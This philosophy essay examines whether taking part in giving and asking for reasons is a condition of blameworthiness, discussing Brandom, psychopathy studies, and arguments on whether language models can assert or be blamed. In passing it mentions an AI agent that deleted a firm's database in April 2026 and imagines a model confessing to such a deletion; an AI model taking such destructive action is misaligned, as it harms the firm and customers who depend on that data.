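Whether the stranger is blameworthy depends largely on which norm he breaks. Nobody should blame him for walking across a burial ground if he had no way of knowing that the local people keep it sacred. But he can be blamed for stabbing the fisherman. If he could be blameworthy only under a practice he shared with his victim, anyone could escape blame by travelling far enough, and soldiers who burned villages abroad would be blameless as long as they never learned the language. A defender of the condition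 will therefore say that taking part in any such practice is enough. But the stranger's own people may see nothing wrong with killing foreigners, and then his participation at home does not explain why he was bound to spare the fisherman.

### Thinking without words

Brandom would deny that the islander or the speechless twin could understand what she was doing. In his view, only those who can give and ask for reasons, and so only language users, have beliefs and intentions in the full sense. Griffin keeps Brandom's idea that the content of a thought depends on its place in inferences, but argues that a thinker can make inferences without language.

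According to Griffin, Brandom shows at most that a practice of exchanging reasons is enough to give thoughts their content, and then writes as if it were necessary. Brandom also confuses what people need in order to say what a creature believes with what the creature needs in order to believe it. An owner needs words to report that her dog thinks there is a rabbit in the hedge, but it does not follow that the dog needs words to think it. Even among people, acting for good reasons and stating them are different skills. Griffin remarks that very experienced hunters are often amazingly inarticulate about what they are doing.

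Donald Davidson argued the opposite. He held that only someone who can interpret language has the concept of a belief, and that only someone with that concept can have beliefs. The second premise is implausible. A toddler who looks for her ball behind the sofa seems to believe that it is there long before she can think about beliefs. Griffin also cites experiments on reasoning by exclusion in apes and young children, such as working out that food missing from one cup must be under the other, though he admits that researchers disagree about how to interpret the animal results. He also mentions Robert Kirk's 1967 thought experiment about a species of ingenious engineers with no language or society. If one of them tested a bridge and then strengthened the joint that had slipped, it would be strange to say that it had no reason for doing so.

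This objection weakens step 3 of the argument, the claim that norms bind only participants. One argument for step 3 is that a norm binds only those who grasp it, that grasping it requires concepts, and that only participants in the practice have concepts. If Griffin is right, the last premise is false.

Even if creatures without language can make inferences, it does not follow that they are bound by norms. A dog may believe that the chops are on the table, infer from the silence that its master is out, and act on both thoughts with no idea that it shouldn't take the chops. For the islander to be bound in the way blame requires, she would have to see the sailor's thirst as a reason against taking the flask, and be able to think afterwards that she had been wrong. Griffin grants that language makes far more inferences available, and these may well include thoughts about one's own reasons. A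 defender of the participation condition could therefore argue that an islander with no words at all is exempt from blame. But she would then be exempt because she cannot think about her own reasons, and other people would matter only because they usually teach this ability.

Griffin suggests that animals may keep score in their own way. In a study James Gould reported in 1984, experimenters trained bees to fetch food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced in the hive to show where the food was, no others set out, but many did once the experimenters had towed the platform to the far shore. Gould thought the most obvious interpretation was that the other bees did not believe there was food in the middle of a lake. In Brandom's terms, they recognised the dancers' commitment without taking it on.

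Griffin's case does not depend on this interpretation, and the gerrymandering argument makes it doubtful, since the bees' behaviour also fits a simple tendency to ignore dances that point to water. Still, the example is awkward for the participation version too. If a group can keep score without language, then bees and wolves may be participants, and participation no longer distinguishes the colleague from the dog.

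### The fluent psychopath

Participation is only a necessary condition on blameworthiness, but defenders of the condition also use it to explain why the colleague, unlike the dog, can be blameworthy. Some philosophers think that psychopaths can easily take part in giving and asking for reasons, yet are no more blameworthy than the dog. If they are right, the explanation is incomplete.

Clinicians usually identify psychopaths with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* gives the usual threshold as 25 or 30 points out of 40. The items include superficial charm, pathological lying, and a lack of remorse and empathy.

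Suppose the colleague who wiped the disk had these traits. She tells the owner that the log was ambiguous, that the engineer could have spoken up, and that the owner herself skipped a check last month. She notices every contradiction in what the others say. When asked, she says that of course it is wrong to destroy customers' documents. But she cares about the customers' trouble only because she might lose her job over it. She meets all three versions of the condition, because she can give reasons, she constantly does, and her coworkers treat her as someone who does.

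In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compares the psychopath to a colour-blind man who "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands" (quoted at length in Larsen 2020, *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*). Such a man can do much more with the word "red" than a parrot that says it. He can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, that nothing is red and green all over, and that a red light means stop. On Cleckley's account, the psychopath has this kind of second-hand mastery of the word "wrong".

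### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

The best-known evidence comes from a task psychologists devised for children. The experimenter describes a transgression, such as talking in class or pulling someone's hair, and asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three reliably say that talking would then be acceptable but hair-pulling would not. They treat the rule against talking as a convention that an authority can lift, and the rule against pulling hair as moral.

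In the 1990s James Blair gave the task to a small sample of imprisoned psychopaths and found that they failed to draw the distinction. He argued that psychopaths lack empathy and so do not see a victim's suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say. Unexpectedly, though, the prisoners tended to say that none of the acts was acceptable, whoever allowed it. If they thought that all wrongs were mere breaches of convention, they should have said that hair-pulling was fine with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that the prisoners wanted to look reformed. His critics replied that the answers might equally show that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

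Later studies only partly supported his finding. Levy reports that when Dolan and Fullam tested young people in 2010, those high in psychopathy could tell which transgressions were moral but could not reliably use independence from authority as the criterion for a moral rule.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to look reformed. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of transgressions and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules. Since the offenders had to sort the list into halves, they gained nothing by condemning everything. Intelligence and some components of psychopathy predicted how accurately they sorted the list, but total psychopathy scores did not.

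Levy thinks this result shows less than it seems to. The offenders had to say what normal people would regard as wrong regardless of the rules, which, he argues, an anthropologist can do for a tribe whose morality she does not share. Telling them how many items belonged in each half also made the task easier. He notes that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, and that offenders who scored high on the emotional component of psychopathy did worse. His distinction between knowing a society's standards and holding them is a good one, and researchers have since tested for it. In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, American online workers said either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others on both questions.

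*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of responses to moral dilemmas, with 4,376 participants in total. In some studies, participants judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. In others, they ranked reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug for a dying wife. Psychopathy correlated at only .16 with unusual decisions and .10 with less developed reasoning, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in either. The analysis did not cover Blair's task, and the sacrifice dilemmas are a doubtful test of moral understanding, since many moral philosophers would also sacrifice the one. Even so, if psychopathy made people unable to understand morality, the correlations should have been larger.

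Psychopaths may make ordinary moral judgments but fail to act on them. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment in which 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they *would* sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. However, these traits were measured by questionnaire, and few of the students can have been clinical psychopaths.

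Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped to run the study of 109 offenders, now argues that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he describes experiments in which words such as "murder" appeared just before prisoners had to make a rapid judgment. The words automatically triggered negative responses in prisoners low in psychopathy. They had much less of this effect, or none, in those high in psychopathy, although unpleasant words with no moral meaning still had it. He gives no sample sizes or effect sizes in this summary. *Implicit vs. explicit dimensions of guilt and dominance in criminal psychopathy* used a different test of automatic associations with 43 psychopathic offenders, 42 other offenders and 26 people with no criminal record. It found no relation between psychopathy and associating oneself with guilt. The two results are compatible,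 because someone can react strongly to the word "murder" without feeling guilty about anything. Together, though, they give only weak support to the idea that psychopaths lack moral responses altogether.

Even psychopaths' lack of empathy is in doubt. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, a 2025 review by Larsen and three colleagues covered 66 studies, in which clinicians had assessed 5,711 participants with the checklist. Of the 1,672 results, 89% showed no statistically significant link between psychopathy and empathy. This doesn't prove that there is no link, since a weak test may miss a real one. But if small samples were hiding a deficit, the larger, more powerful studies should have found significant links more often than the smaller ones, and they found them less often. Larsen's earlier proposal that psychopaths have weaker moral emotions, rather than none, fits this evidence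 better than Cleckley's comparison with colour-blindness.

### Why philosophers disagree about excusing them

Philosophers who excuse psychopaths usually start from the premise that a responsible agent must know what she is doing and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* puts it, the moral reasons that bear on it. Levy once argued on these grounds that psychopaths deserve very little blame even for breaking conventions. Most people see that jumping a queue wrongs those who are waiting. Someone who cannot see this breaks only the rule about queues, which Levy says is like a rule of fashion to such a person.

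His 2014 argument is that psychopaths cannot intend a harm to a *person*, whether or not they know moral rules. He claims that intending such a harm requires understanding what makes persons valuable, and that psychopaths cannot understand this because they have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to relive the past and imagine the future. On this view, a psychopath who hurts a man expresses at most the kind of ill will that other people express in hurting an animal. But this requirement seems too strict. A mugger who lives from day to day and rarely thinks about anyone's future, including his own, still seems to wrong his victim as a person.

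Sinnott-Armstrong grants that a psychopath's crimes reflect his character but denies that he is a fitting target of resentment or punishment. He points out that under many insanity laws, the defence depends on whether the defendant could appreciate that the act was wrong, which the law distinguishes from merely knowing it. He would find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure treatment centres. Shaw, in *Legal Responsibility*, suggests that a reasonable doubt about their capacity for moral understanding should be enough to exempt them from punishment, which would exempt many of them given the state of the evidence. This rule is sensible for courts because they might otherwise punish an innocent person, but a reasonable doubt about whether psychopaths are blameworthy does not show that they aren't.

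On the other side, Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that the distinction in Blair's task does not support the conclusions theorists have drawn from it. Levy agrees that the task does not test for morality as such. A boxer can give his opponent permission to punch him, yet the rule against punching people is surely moral. Others hold that an agent who knows an act is forbidden has at least some responsibility for it, even if he does not see why it is forbidden. Scanlon and Arpaly think a psychopath's complete disregard for other people is a reason to blame him.

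Much of this disagreement is about responsibility rather than psychopaths. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, distinguishes theories that hold agents responsible only for what they have chosen, directly or indirectly, from theories that hold them responsible for whatever is properly attributable to them. Someone who holds the second kind of theory can accept everything Cleckley wrote about psychopaths and still blame them, because their callousness is attributable to them.

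The scorekeeping rules favour this second group more than one might expect. In Brandom's game, a speaker need not be sincere to be committed. If the psychopathic colleague tells a customer that destroying people's documents is wrong, the owner may hold her to it, just as she may hold a liar to his lie. So the other participants count the colleague as committed. She may be unable to see the norm as giving her a reason, but the score does not record that. A defender might say that she is not really taking part in moral discussion, since she only tracks what others say, like Levy's anthropologist. But then nobody could tell who was taking part without first knowing who understood moral reasons, and participation could not explain that understanding.

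### The version that survives

A capacity version that does not require speech handles these cases best. On this version, an agent can be blameworthy only if, when it acted, it could treat considerations as counting for or against the act, including objections someone else might have raised, and could have come to see that the act was wrong. The woman after her stroke, the silent driver and the stranger all meet this requirement, and the islander does too if she really understands what the water means to the sailor. As far as anyone can tell, the dog does not meet it. The psychopath probably meets it to some degree, and if Larsen is right that the psychopath's deficit is a matter of degree, the psychopath's blameworthiness may be too.

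A defender of this version must give up most of step 3 and can no longer argue that, because norms need a practice, a solitary agent cannot be blameworthy. Exchanging reasons with others becomes the usual way of acquiring the capacity and the best evidence that someone has it. The condition also becomes much less distinctive, since it adds little to the usual requirement of responding to reasons except that the reasons include other people's objections.

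It also makes some people harder to judge. People usually find out whether someone can appreciate an objection by raising it and listening to the reply. This is less reliable with the woman after her stroke, who may be unable to reply, and with the psychopath, who may reply very well whether or not the objection means anything to her.

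## Whether participation comes before responsibility

The participation condition may be circular, because the ability to take in an objection and see that one acted wrongly is close to what many people mean by being a responsible agent. The condition says that the colleague must be able to give and ask for reasons before she can be blameworthy. But perhaps nothing she says can count as a reason unless she is already responsible for what she says.

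Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that responsibility does come first, and they draw a conclusion about machines. Their argument starts from Brandom's account of assertion:

1. To assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for justifying what one says.
2. So only a moral agent, someone whom others can hold morally responsible, can assert anything.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
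4. So machines cannot assert anything.

If they are right, a colleague who says the backup is complete gives the owner a reason to believe it, but the same sentence from a language model does not by itself give the owner a reason.

Most people who write on the ethics of AI accept step 3, but for different reasons. Some say that computers have no intentions of their own, others that they are tools for which people must answer. Sparrow and Flenady prefer an argument based on Wittgenstein. They think we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse, of punishing it, and of feeling remorse ourselves if we punished it unjustly. We use a person's face and tone of voice to tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences. A machine that looks like a filing cabinet has no expressive face or body, so they think the idea that it really feels remorse, rather than only seeming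 to, has no content. They admit that this is controversial, but say the rest of their argument works for anyone who accepts step 3 for another reason.

Combining this argument with the participation condition creates a circle. The condition makes participation necessary for being open to blame, and Sparrow and Flenady make being open to blame necessary for participation. The two claims are consistent, because two things can each require the other, as buying and selling do, but then neither can explain the other. A defender of the condition who says that a language model cannot be blameworthy because it makes no assertions cannot add that it makes no assertions because nobody can hold it responsible. Sparrow and Flenady themselves avoid the circle because their reason for step 3 concerns bodies, not participation.

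### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady compare the outputs of AI to the squawks of Brandom's parrot. A listener can learn from a squawk that something is red, although the parrot has asserted nothing. They argue that AI outputs may likewise track the facts but do not describe them, and have no conceptual content. Someone who watches a model's reports for months and finds them reliable may form beliefs based on them, but she is responsible for doing so.

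A human can make up for this by vouching for the machine. If the engineer tells the staff that they can trust the model's reports about backups, he takes on a commitment that he may have to defend. Sparrow and Flenady think people seldom notice that machines do not testify because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has nearly always vouched for them already. If a report turns out to be false and the engineer says only that "the machine said so", he excuses himself without justifying the claim. To justify it, he must give reasons for trusting the machine. He need not explain all its workings, since it may be enough that someone with a record of good judgment has found it reliable over time. Who is qualified to vouch depends on the wider community, which can change its mind. So in their view people can compensate for the testimony gap but never remove it.

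This part of their case is useful whether or not machines can assert things. It explains, for example, why having a human carry out an attack may not help. If a machine lists targets and soldiers routinely attack them, the soldiers act on a claim that perhaps nobody vouches for. It also identifies an injustice that a firm could easily commit by holding a clerk responsible for a model's reports when he never agreed to vouch for them and cannot check them.

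Sparrow and Flenady foresee the objection that a machine might connect its words as people do, and reply in a footnote that the connections between concepts extend to action. ChatGPT, they write, could already sometimes "report" that red things are coloured and not green, but it could not stop when a light turned red, nor could anyone hold it responsible for failing to stop. They count this against its having the concept of red. Brandom makes a similar point about a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. According to Brandom, the child does not really mean it, because he does not know to grab his favourite toy and run.

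The claim about stopping was reasonable for chatbots but does not hold for the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. When Sparrow and Flenady wrote, driverless cars already stopped at red lights but didn't discuss the colour red. An agent built on a language model can do both. If a firm connects one to its servers and tells it to halt an update whenever a status light turns red, it can halt the update and then explain why red meant stop. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 could clearly act. Sparrow and Flenady wrote that their account would still hold if machines could trace the connections between concepts, as long as this ability weakened when it came to practical commitments. It no longer obviously weakens for anything a computer can do through other software.

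Machines that can act do not undermine the other half of the footnote, which concerns responsibility. Being able to delete a database does not make anyone a fitting target of blame for deleting it, and a trainer could teach the parrot to fly away from red things without making it answerable for staying put. But that half only repeats step 3. Once machines can act on their words, failure to act is no longer separate evidence that they lack concepts. The argument then depends almost entirely on the claims that nobody can hold machines responsible and that assertion requires that kind of responsibility.

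### Respect and the closed tab

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion about assertion through a different argument. He starts from Paul Grice's view that a conversation is a joint activity to which each person contributes what its purpose requires. A cooperative speaker must therefore have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. If a customer asks when his car will be ready, a clerk with discursive respect tries to give a true, relevant and informative answer.

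In a joint activity, a partner who receives this respect owes it in return. If one partner does her share and the other ignores her aims, he is free riding. So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same. Almotahari argues that we don't. The owner owes her colleague an explanation or an apology if she walks off while the colleague is in mid-sentence, but she owes a model nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is still answering. He infers that present-day models lack discursive respect, so they cannot be cooperative speakers. He also holds that being able to assert means being able to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, and concludes that models cannot assert anything.

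He then questions whether models know what sentences mean. Someone who understands what winning at chess is also knows that players normally try to win. Similarly, he argues, someone who understands what it is for a sentence to be true knows how to use truth as a guide to what to assert, and a speaker without discursive respect does not know this. He presents this as a challenge to those who credit models with understanding, and does not claim to prove that models have none.

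The example of the closed tab supports less than Almotahari needs. The owner may owe the model nothing because it gives no weight to her aims, or because it is not the kind of thing to which anyone can owe anything. He leans towards the second explanation, suggesting that discursive disrespect cannot hurt present-day models as it hurts people, for example by making them feel small. But a clerk whom rudeness cannot hurt could still take trouble over customers' questions and tell them what they wanted to know. Almotahari can say that a state counts as discursive respect only if it creates the debt, but then he has to show why assertion requires such a state, and not just attention to the listener's aims. He also cites the observation that developers train models to produce plausible text whether or not it is true. That describes the first stage of training better than later stages, in which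 developers use automatic checks to reward correct answers.

Almotahari sets aside very young children and people with severe mental disabilities. He says that they can pass on knowledge, but not by assertion in his technical sense, and that others do not blame them for being uncooperative. His argument also does not show that participation and blameworthiness each require the other. Sparrow and Flenady require a speaker to be someone whom others can blame, while Almotahari requires her to be someone whom others can wrong. People can wrong a baby but cannot fittingly blame it. If he is right and the participation condition is also true, it follows only that anything blameworthy must be something that people can wrong.

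### Breaking the circle

A defender of the participation condition might accept that participation and responsibility arise together. *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity* attributes a view like this to Hegel, in which selves and communities are "jointly synthesized" when people recognise one another. The view is believable for children, who gradually come to give reasons and to be seriously blamed at about the same pace. But a defender who accepts it can no longer say that a dog is blameless *because* it takes no part in giving reasons, since it would be equally true that the dog takes no part because it is not responsible.

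It is better to separate responsibility for claims from moral responsibility and to put responsibility for claims first. Laitinen's *Reason in Philosophy*, a review of Brandom's 2009 book of the same name, sets out the tasks that Brandom gives to anyone who makes judgments. They must give up incompatible commitments, draw the consequences of those they keep, and be ready to give reasons for them. Laitinen doubts that they should draw all the consequences, since many do not matter. If someone neglects these tasks, others can correct her, but they need not resent her. On this view, she becomes responsible for her claims by taking part in the practice, but she needs something more to be morally responsible, such as an understanding of other people's interests.

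This separation exposes a gap in Sparrow and Flenady's argument, because step 1 concerns responsibility for justifying a claim, while step 2 requires moral responsibility. Suppose that psychopaths are exempt from moral blame, as some philosophers believe. Step 2 would then imply that a psychopathic clerk could not tell a customer that the office closes at six. But she could, and if she turned out to be wrong, the customer could ask her where she got the idea, and she could correct herself without being capable of remorse. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people feel shame about careless claims and that professional bodies punish members for serious errors. This shows that claims can bring moral responsibility with them, but not that only morally responsible people can make claims.

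An account of responsibility for claims risks making it too thin. Brandom calls one very thin kind the "Queen's shilling" sense, after the coin that recruits to the British forces accepted. A person becomes responsible in this sense by doing something that entitles others to hold her to it, whether or not she knows that it does. He does not consider this full responsibility. The separation works only if speakers owe reasons to those who challenge them, not if others have merely come to expect reasons from them.

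### The good chess player

Brandom would trace both kinds of responsibility to reciprocal recognition, an idea he finds in Hegel. In *Recollection and Recognition*, Brandom (2019) explains it as a correction to Kant. On his reading, Kant holds that a rational agent makes herself responsible by taking herself to be responsible. When the colleague decides to check every file, her decision binds her. Her authority to bind herself belongs to her dignity as a rational being. Other people don't give her this authority, but they have a duty to respect it.

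Brandom objects that if the colleague's own attitude settled what her decision required, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and so nothing would really bind her. He therefore holds that she is responsible for checking files only if she acknowledges this responsibility, somebody else holds her to it, and each recognises the other's authority to adopt such attitudes. Together these conditions are enough to make the responsibility real. If any is missing, it is only "virtual", something that a person claims or alleges. This account makes attitudes sufficient for statuses as well as necessary, which Brandom notes elsewhere is a stronger claim than that people are bound only by norms they accept as legitimate.

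Brandom gives the example of a woman who thinks of herself as a good chess player. According to him, she is one only if the people she considers good at chess agree. She decides whose opinion counts but not what that opinion is, and she ought to reconsider if they do not think she is good.

The example is less convincing than it looks. An unknown woman who beat every grandmaster online under a false name would be good at chess whether or not anyone had recognised her. Recognition could make her a grandmaster or president of the club, because those are titles. Some of the colleague's statuses, such as her permission to delete files, are like titles. A defender of the recognition version has to settle whether blameworthiness is like a title or like skill at chess.

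### False confessions and self-serving contempt

Suppose the staff hold a hearing, find the thermostat guilty and throw it away. Brandom would not say that this makes it blameworthy. He uses "Mastery" for the idea that one party's attitude can create a status by itself, and he regards this idea as incoherent. The staff's attitudes are not enough, because the thermostat acknowledges nothing and recognises nobody.

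It is less clear what Brandom should say when both sides agree. For example, a grown woman's relatives might always have told her that her father drinks because of her. She believes them and often apologises for it. She and her relatives accept each other as people entitled to judge such things, so all the attitudes Brandom asks for are present, but she is not to blame for her father's drinking. A language model that confesses to destroying a database presents a different difficulty. The staff may accept its confession and even forgive it, but recognition is mutual only if the confession expresses an attitude, and the staff's own attitudes cannot settle whether it does.

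Refusing recognition has worse consequences. Consider a slaveholder who beats a slave. She holds him responsible, but he acknowledges no responsibility to her and denies that she has authority to judge him. On Brandom's model, his responsibility to her is only virtual, so he avoids owing her an answer by despising her. Brandom says in his teaching notes that the attitudes of a whole community create statuses, so one man's contempt does not settle whether he is responsible. But the community consists of those who recognise and are recognised, and a slaveholding society may not count slaves as members. Kant's view gives a better result, because the slave's dignity does not depend on what anyone thinks of her.

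### What the word "copper" commits a speaker to

Brandom replies that people's attitudes create normative statuses but can still be wrong about what those statuses are. His example is someone who says that a coin is copper. By choosing that word, she commits herself to whatever really follows from the coin's being copper. She doesn't choose what follows, so she is committed to its conducting electricity even if she has never heard of conductors.

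On this view, the relatives are wrong about the daughter because saying that something is her fault commits them to the claim that she did something to bring it about. The slaveholders hold one another answerable because they can all understand an accusation and reply to it. The slaves can do this too, so the slaveholders' own practice commits them to a conclusion they refuse to draw. Brandom compares the development of norms to judge-made law, in which later judges can find that an earlier decision was mistaken. A later generation can similarly find that the slaves were owed recognition all along.

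This reply preserves much of his account. When a parliament bans the sale of poisons, it makes selling arsenic illegal, but it does not make arsenic poisonous. A community's attitudes might likewise create the practice of holding people answerable, while facts about each person settle whether she is answerable. But then her standing does not depend on recognition, whereas Brandom says that an acknowledged responsibility becomes real only if someone else actually holds the person to it. If the slave's abilities give her standing before anyone grants it, Brandom has to drop this requirement, and the recognition version of the participation condition loses its best support.

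The comparison with copper also raises what Laitinen calls the Euthyphro question, after Plato's dialogue about whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy. Copper conducts electricity whatever anyone believes, so beliefs about copper can be wrong. If something about the slave likewise makes it wrong to exclude her, then recognition does not create her standing. Laitinen notes that many philosophers believe in reasons of this kind, such as the reason to avoid causing suffering, which holds whatever commitments people have made. If nothing about her makes excluding her wrong, the slaveholders' attitudes can be judged only against those of later generations, who may be no wiser. Brandom accepts that no community's account of right and wrong is final, and this applies to the societies that abolished slavery as well as to those that practised it.

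Recognition therefore cannot be the common source of participation and moral responsibility, although it does explain titles, offices and permissions. More plausibly, responsibility for claims comes first, and moral responsibility requires further abilities. Other people may help someone acquire these abilities but cannot confer them by decree. Users likewise cannot make a language model that lacks them blameworthy by accepting its apologies, nor could they take the abilities away, if it ever had them, by refusing to listen.

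## Whether the condition limits forward-looking blame

Blame may be one way people help each other acquire the abilities that moral responsibility requires, and some philosophers justify it on this ground. Their view is forward-looking because it appeals to the good that blame does, but they care about much the same abilities as defenders of the participation condition. If they could adopt the condition, they could answer the overextension objection, which is that blame justified by its good effects would apply even to thermostats.

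### Resetting and asking

A forward-looking theorist who adopts the condition can argue like this:

1. Good effects on later conduct justify blaming someone.
2. To blame someone is to call on them to answer for what they did.
3. Nobody can call on a thermostat or a dog to answer.
4. So changing a thermostat or a dog, however useful, is not blaming it.

A critic will say that this argument succeeds only because of how it defines "blame". If good effects are all that justifies blame, the owner resets the thermostat and reproaches her colleague for the same reason, and it hardly matters that we call only the reproach "blame".

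A better reply looks at the effects of blame. If the owner has set the thermostat to the wrong temperature, it will keep the room at that temperature. But if she reproaches the colleague for not checking a file, the colleague may answer that each check takes an hour and that nobody, including the owner, has done one since March. The owner may then change the rule. Blame that calls for an answer can therefore correct the person who blames, and even the norm, which resetting a thermostat cannot do. This gives the theorist a forward-looking reason to treat participants differently, though it shows only that blaming a dog would do less good, not that a dog cannot be blameworthy.

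The condition also does not protect innocent people who are participants. Suppose the owner could frighten the whole staff into checking files by blaming the engineer, who was on holiday when the records disappeared. The condition does not exclude him, because he is a participant. Step 2 helps more, because if the owner really asks him to answer for the loss, he will say that he was away. If she keeps reproaching him after that, she is no longer asking him to answer for it.

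### Blame that builds the ability to answer

On older forward-looking theories, the only purpose of praise and blame was to improve behaviour. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, contrasts these theories with instrumentalist accounts, on which praise and blame make people more sensitive to moral reasons. Vargas (2013), in *Building Better Beings*, calls his instrumentalist account the agency cultivation model. He uses it to justify a whole system of responsibility practices, so a person may blame a colleague who will never improve, provided that the general practice of blaming wrongdoers does enough good.

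The model can also exclude the dog. A scolding may stop the dog from taking the chops, but it will not make the dog sensitive to the fact that they belong to somebody else. The model requires sensitivity to moral considerations, which someone could have without being able to put reasons into words. It is therefore closest to the capacity version of the condition that does not require speech.

*Beyond the Moral Influence Theory* argues that Vargas's model is much less distinctive than it seems and has all the defects of the older theories. But a colleague who has come to care about the customers and one who has only learned to avoid a scene will behave differently when nobody could find out whether they had checked a file. Getting a colleague to care is therefore a different aim from getting them to avoid a scene, even if the owner uses the same reproach for both and may be unable to tell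 which one it has achieved.

McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, gives the call for an answer a larger role. She argues roughly as follows:

1. The ability to recognise and respond to moral reasons is a skill, like speaking a language. It comes in degrees, grows with practice and fades with disuse.
2. Moral reasons largely concern how people should treat one another, which they work out together, so this skill depends on feedback from other people.
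3. Blame gives such feedback. It asks a wrongdoer to explain or justify what she did or, failing that, to admit the fault and commit herself to doing better.
4. By responding, the wrongdoer develops the skill.
5. So all that a responsible agent needs is to be susceptible to this influence, experienced as a moral demand.

McGeer calls blame "proleptic", a term she takes from Bernard Williams, because blame helps bring about the ability it presupposes. If the colleague understands the owner's complaint, regrets what she did and promises to check in future, the owner's forgiveness makes her more confident that she can. If the colleague is indignant instead, they argue, and either of them may learn from it.

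Step 5 requires less of an agent than the capacity version does. That version concerns what the agent could do when she acted, while McGeer asks whether blame could later make her sensitive to the reasons she missed. McGeer thinks that theories that focus on the moment of action have trouble explaining why anyone deserves blame. If the colleague's ability to respond to reasons was intact but failed that afternoon, her failure looks like a glitch, and she seems to deserve consolation. McGeer therefore treats "you could have done otherwise" as partly an exhortation, a way of telling the colleague that she has what it takes to do better. The blame need not succeed, and only good evidence of a psychological disorder would exempt her.

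Blame can also make people worse. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) uses street gangs and online incel communities as examples of social environments that undermine moral agency. A gang member who refuses to beat up a witness might have to explain to his friends why he let them down, and come to feel guilty about refusing. He is exchanging reasons with them, so participation in that practice doesn't guarantee that blame will have good effects. A forward-looking theorist also needs a standard of improvement, which she cannot get just by looking at what people blame one another for.

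### Blaming a child who cannot answer yet

Suppose the father of the three-year-old finds her at the keyboard and says crossly, "Why did you do that? Now people can't get their cars." She says, "Because." He suggests she wanted to see the letters move, she nods, and he tells her to ask first next time. A year later she may say, "But you let me yesterday," and he may have to admit she has a point.

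Exchanges like this one raise a problem for anyone who thinks that blame creates participants:

1. Only participants can be fitting targets of blame.
2. Children become participants partly because adults blame them.
3. So some of the blame that makes children participants is unfitting.

The condition is awkward for a forward-looking theorist, because blame may do the most good in exactly the cases where the condition makes it unfitting.

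She could accept the conclusion but maintain that the father is right to blame his daughter anyway. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, suggest that blaming children who are not fully blameworthy can be permissible, all things considered, perhaps because of the good consequences, but that this does not make the blame fitting or deserved. This reply saves the condition, but if developing people's abilities is what justifies blame, the theory's best examples become cases of unfitting blame. As McGeer points out, adults must practise the skill to keep it, so the theory also applies to the colleague, though it explains less about her than about the child.

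A more plausible reply is that the conclusion does not follow. Parents talk to babies long before the babies can reply, and the babies still learn to converse. With each reproach, a parent can ask for slightly more than the child can manage while relying on something she can already do, such as following her father's gaze to the blank screen. No single reproach has to turn a complete outsider into a participant. If participation comes in degrees, as McGeer thinks the underlying skill does, blameworthiness may come in degrees too, and a mild reproach may be partly fitting.

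Even so, an ability the child acquires later cannot make her blameworthy for what she did earlier. Suppose the father explains what happened and she understands it by bedtime. She was still not to blame for pressing the keys that morning, when she had no idea that the letters had anything to do with cars. McGeer would rather ask whether someone deserves the feedback she needs to develop, and she argues that we fail to respect people as persons if we withhold it. This seems true, but a pupil also deserves to have somebody correct her spelling, whether or not the mistakes are her fault. Deserving help to do better is different from deserving blame for what one did. McGeer admits that her notion of desert is not the traditional one.

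### Is sensitivity to approval enough?

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) doubts that blame can directly teach anyone to respond to moral reasons. She imagines a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment may lead the man to apologise and to keep his promises in future. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out why he did it, so the resentment is not what made it wrong. Gogoshin concludes that resentment can accompany a moral reason, but the only reason it directly supplies is the wish to avoid the pain of being resented. Similarly, a father's cross voice can train his daughter to leave a keyboard alone, but if she comes to understand why she should, that understanding comes from something else.

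Gogoshin is right to separate the sting from the reason, but when we blame someone and ask them for an answer, our blame can include both. When the father says that people can't get their cars, he draws his daughter's attention to what was wrong with pressing the keys. His blame is distinct from that reason, but it can still teach her to look out for such reasons. Psychologists would have to determine how much children learn from the cross voice and how much from the words.

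Gogoshin also argues that some robots could be morally responsible:

1. To find out what a responsible agent is, we should look at what our practices of holding people responsible respond to.
2. We cannot observe people's reasons, and our praise and blame directly influence only behaviour.
3. So these practices reflect and develop only the capacity to conform reliably to moral norms.
4. A robot could have this capacity.
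5. So a robot could be morally responsible.

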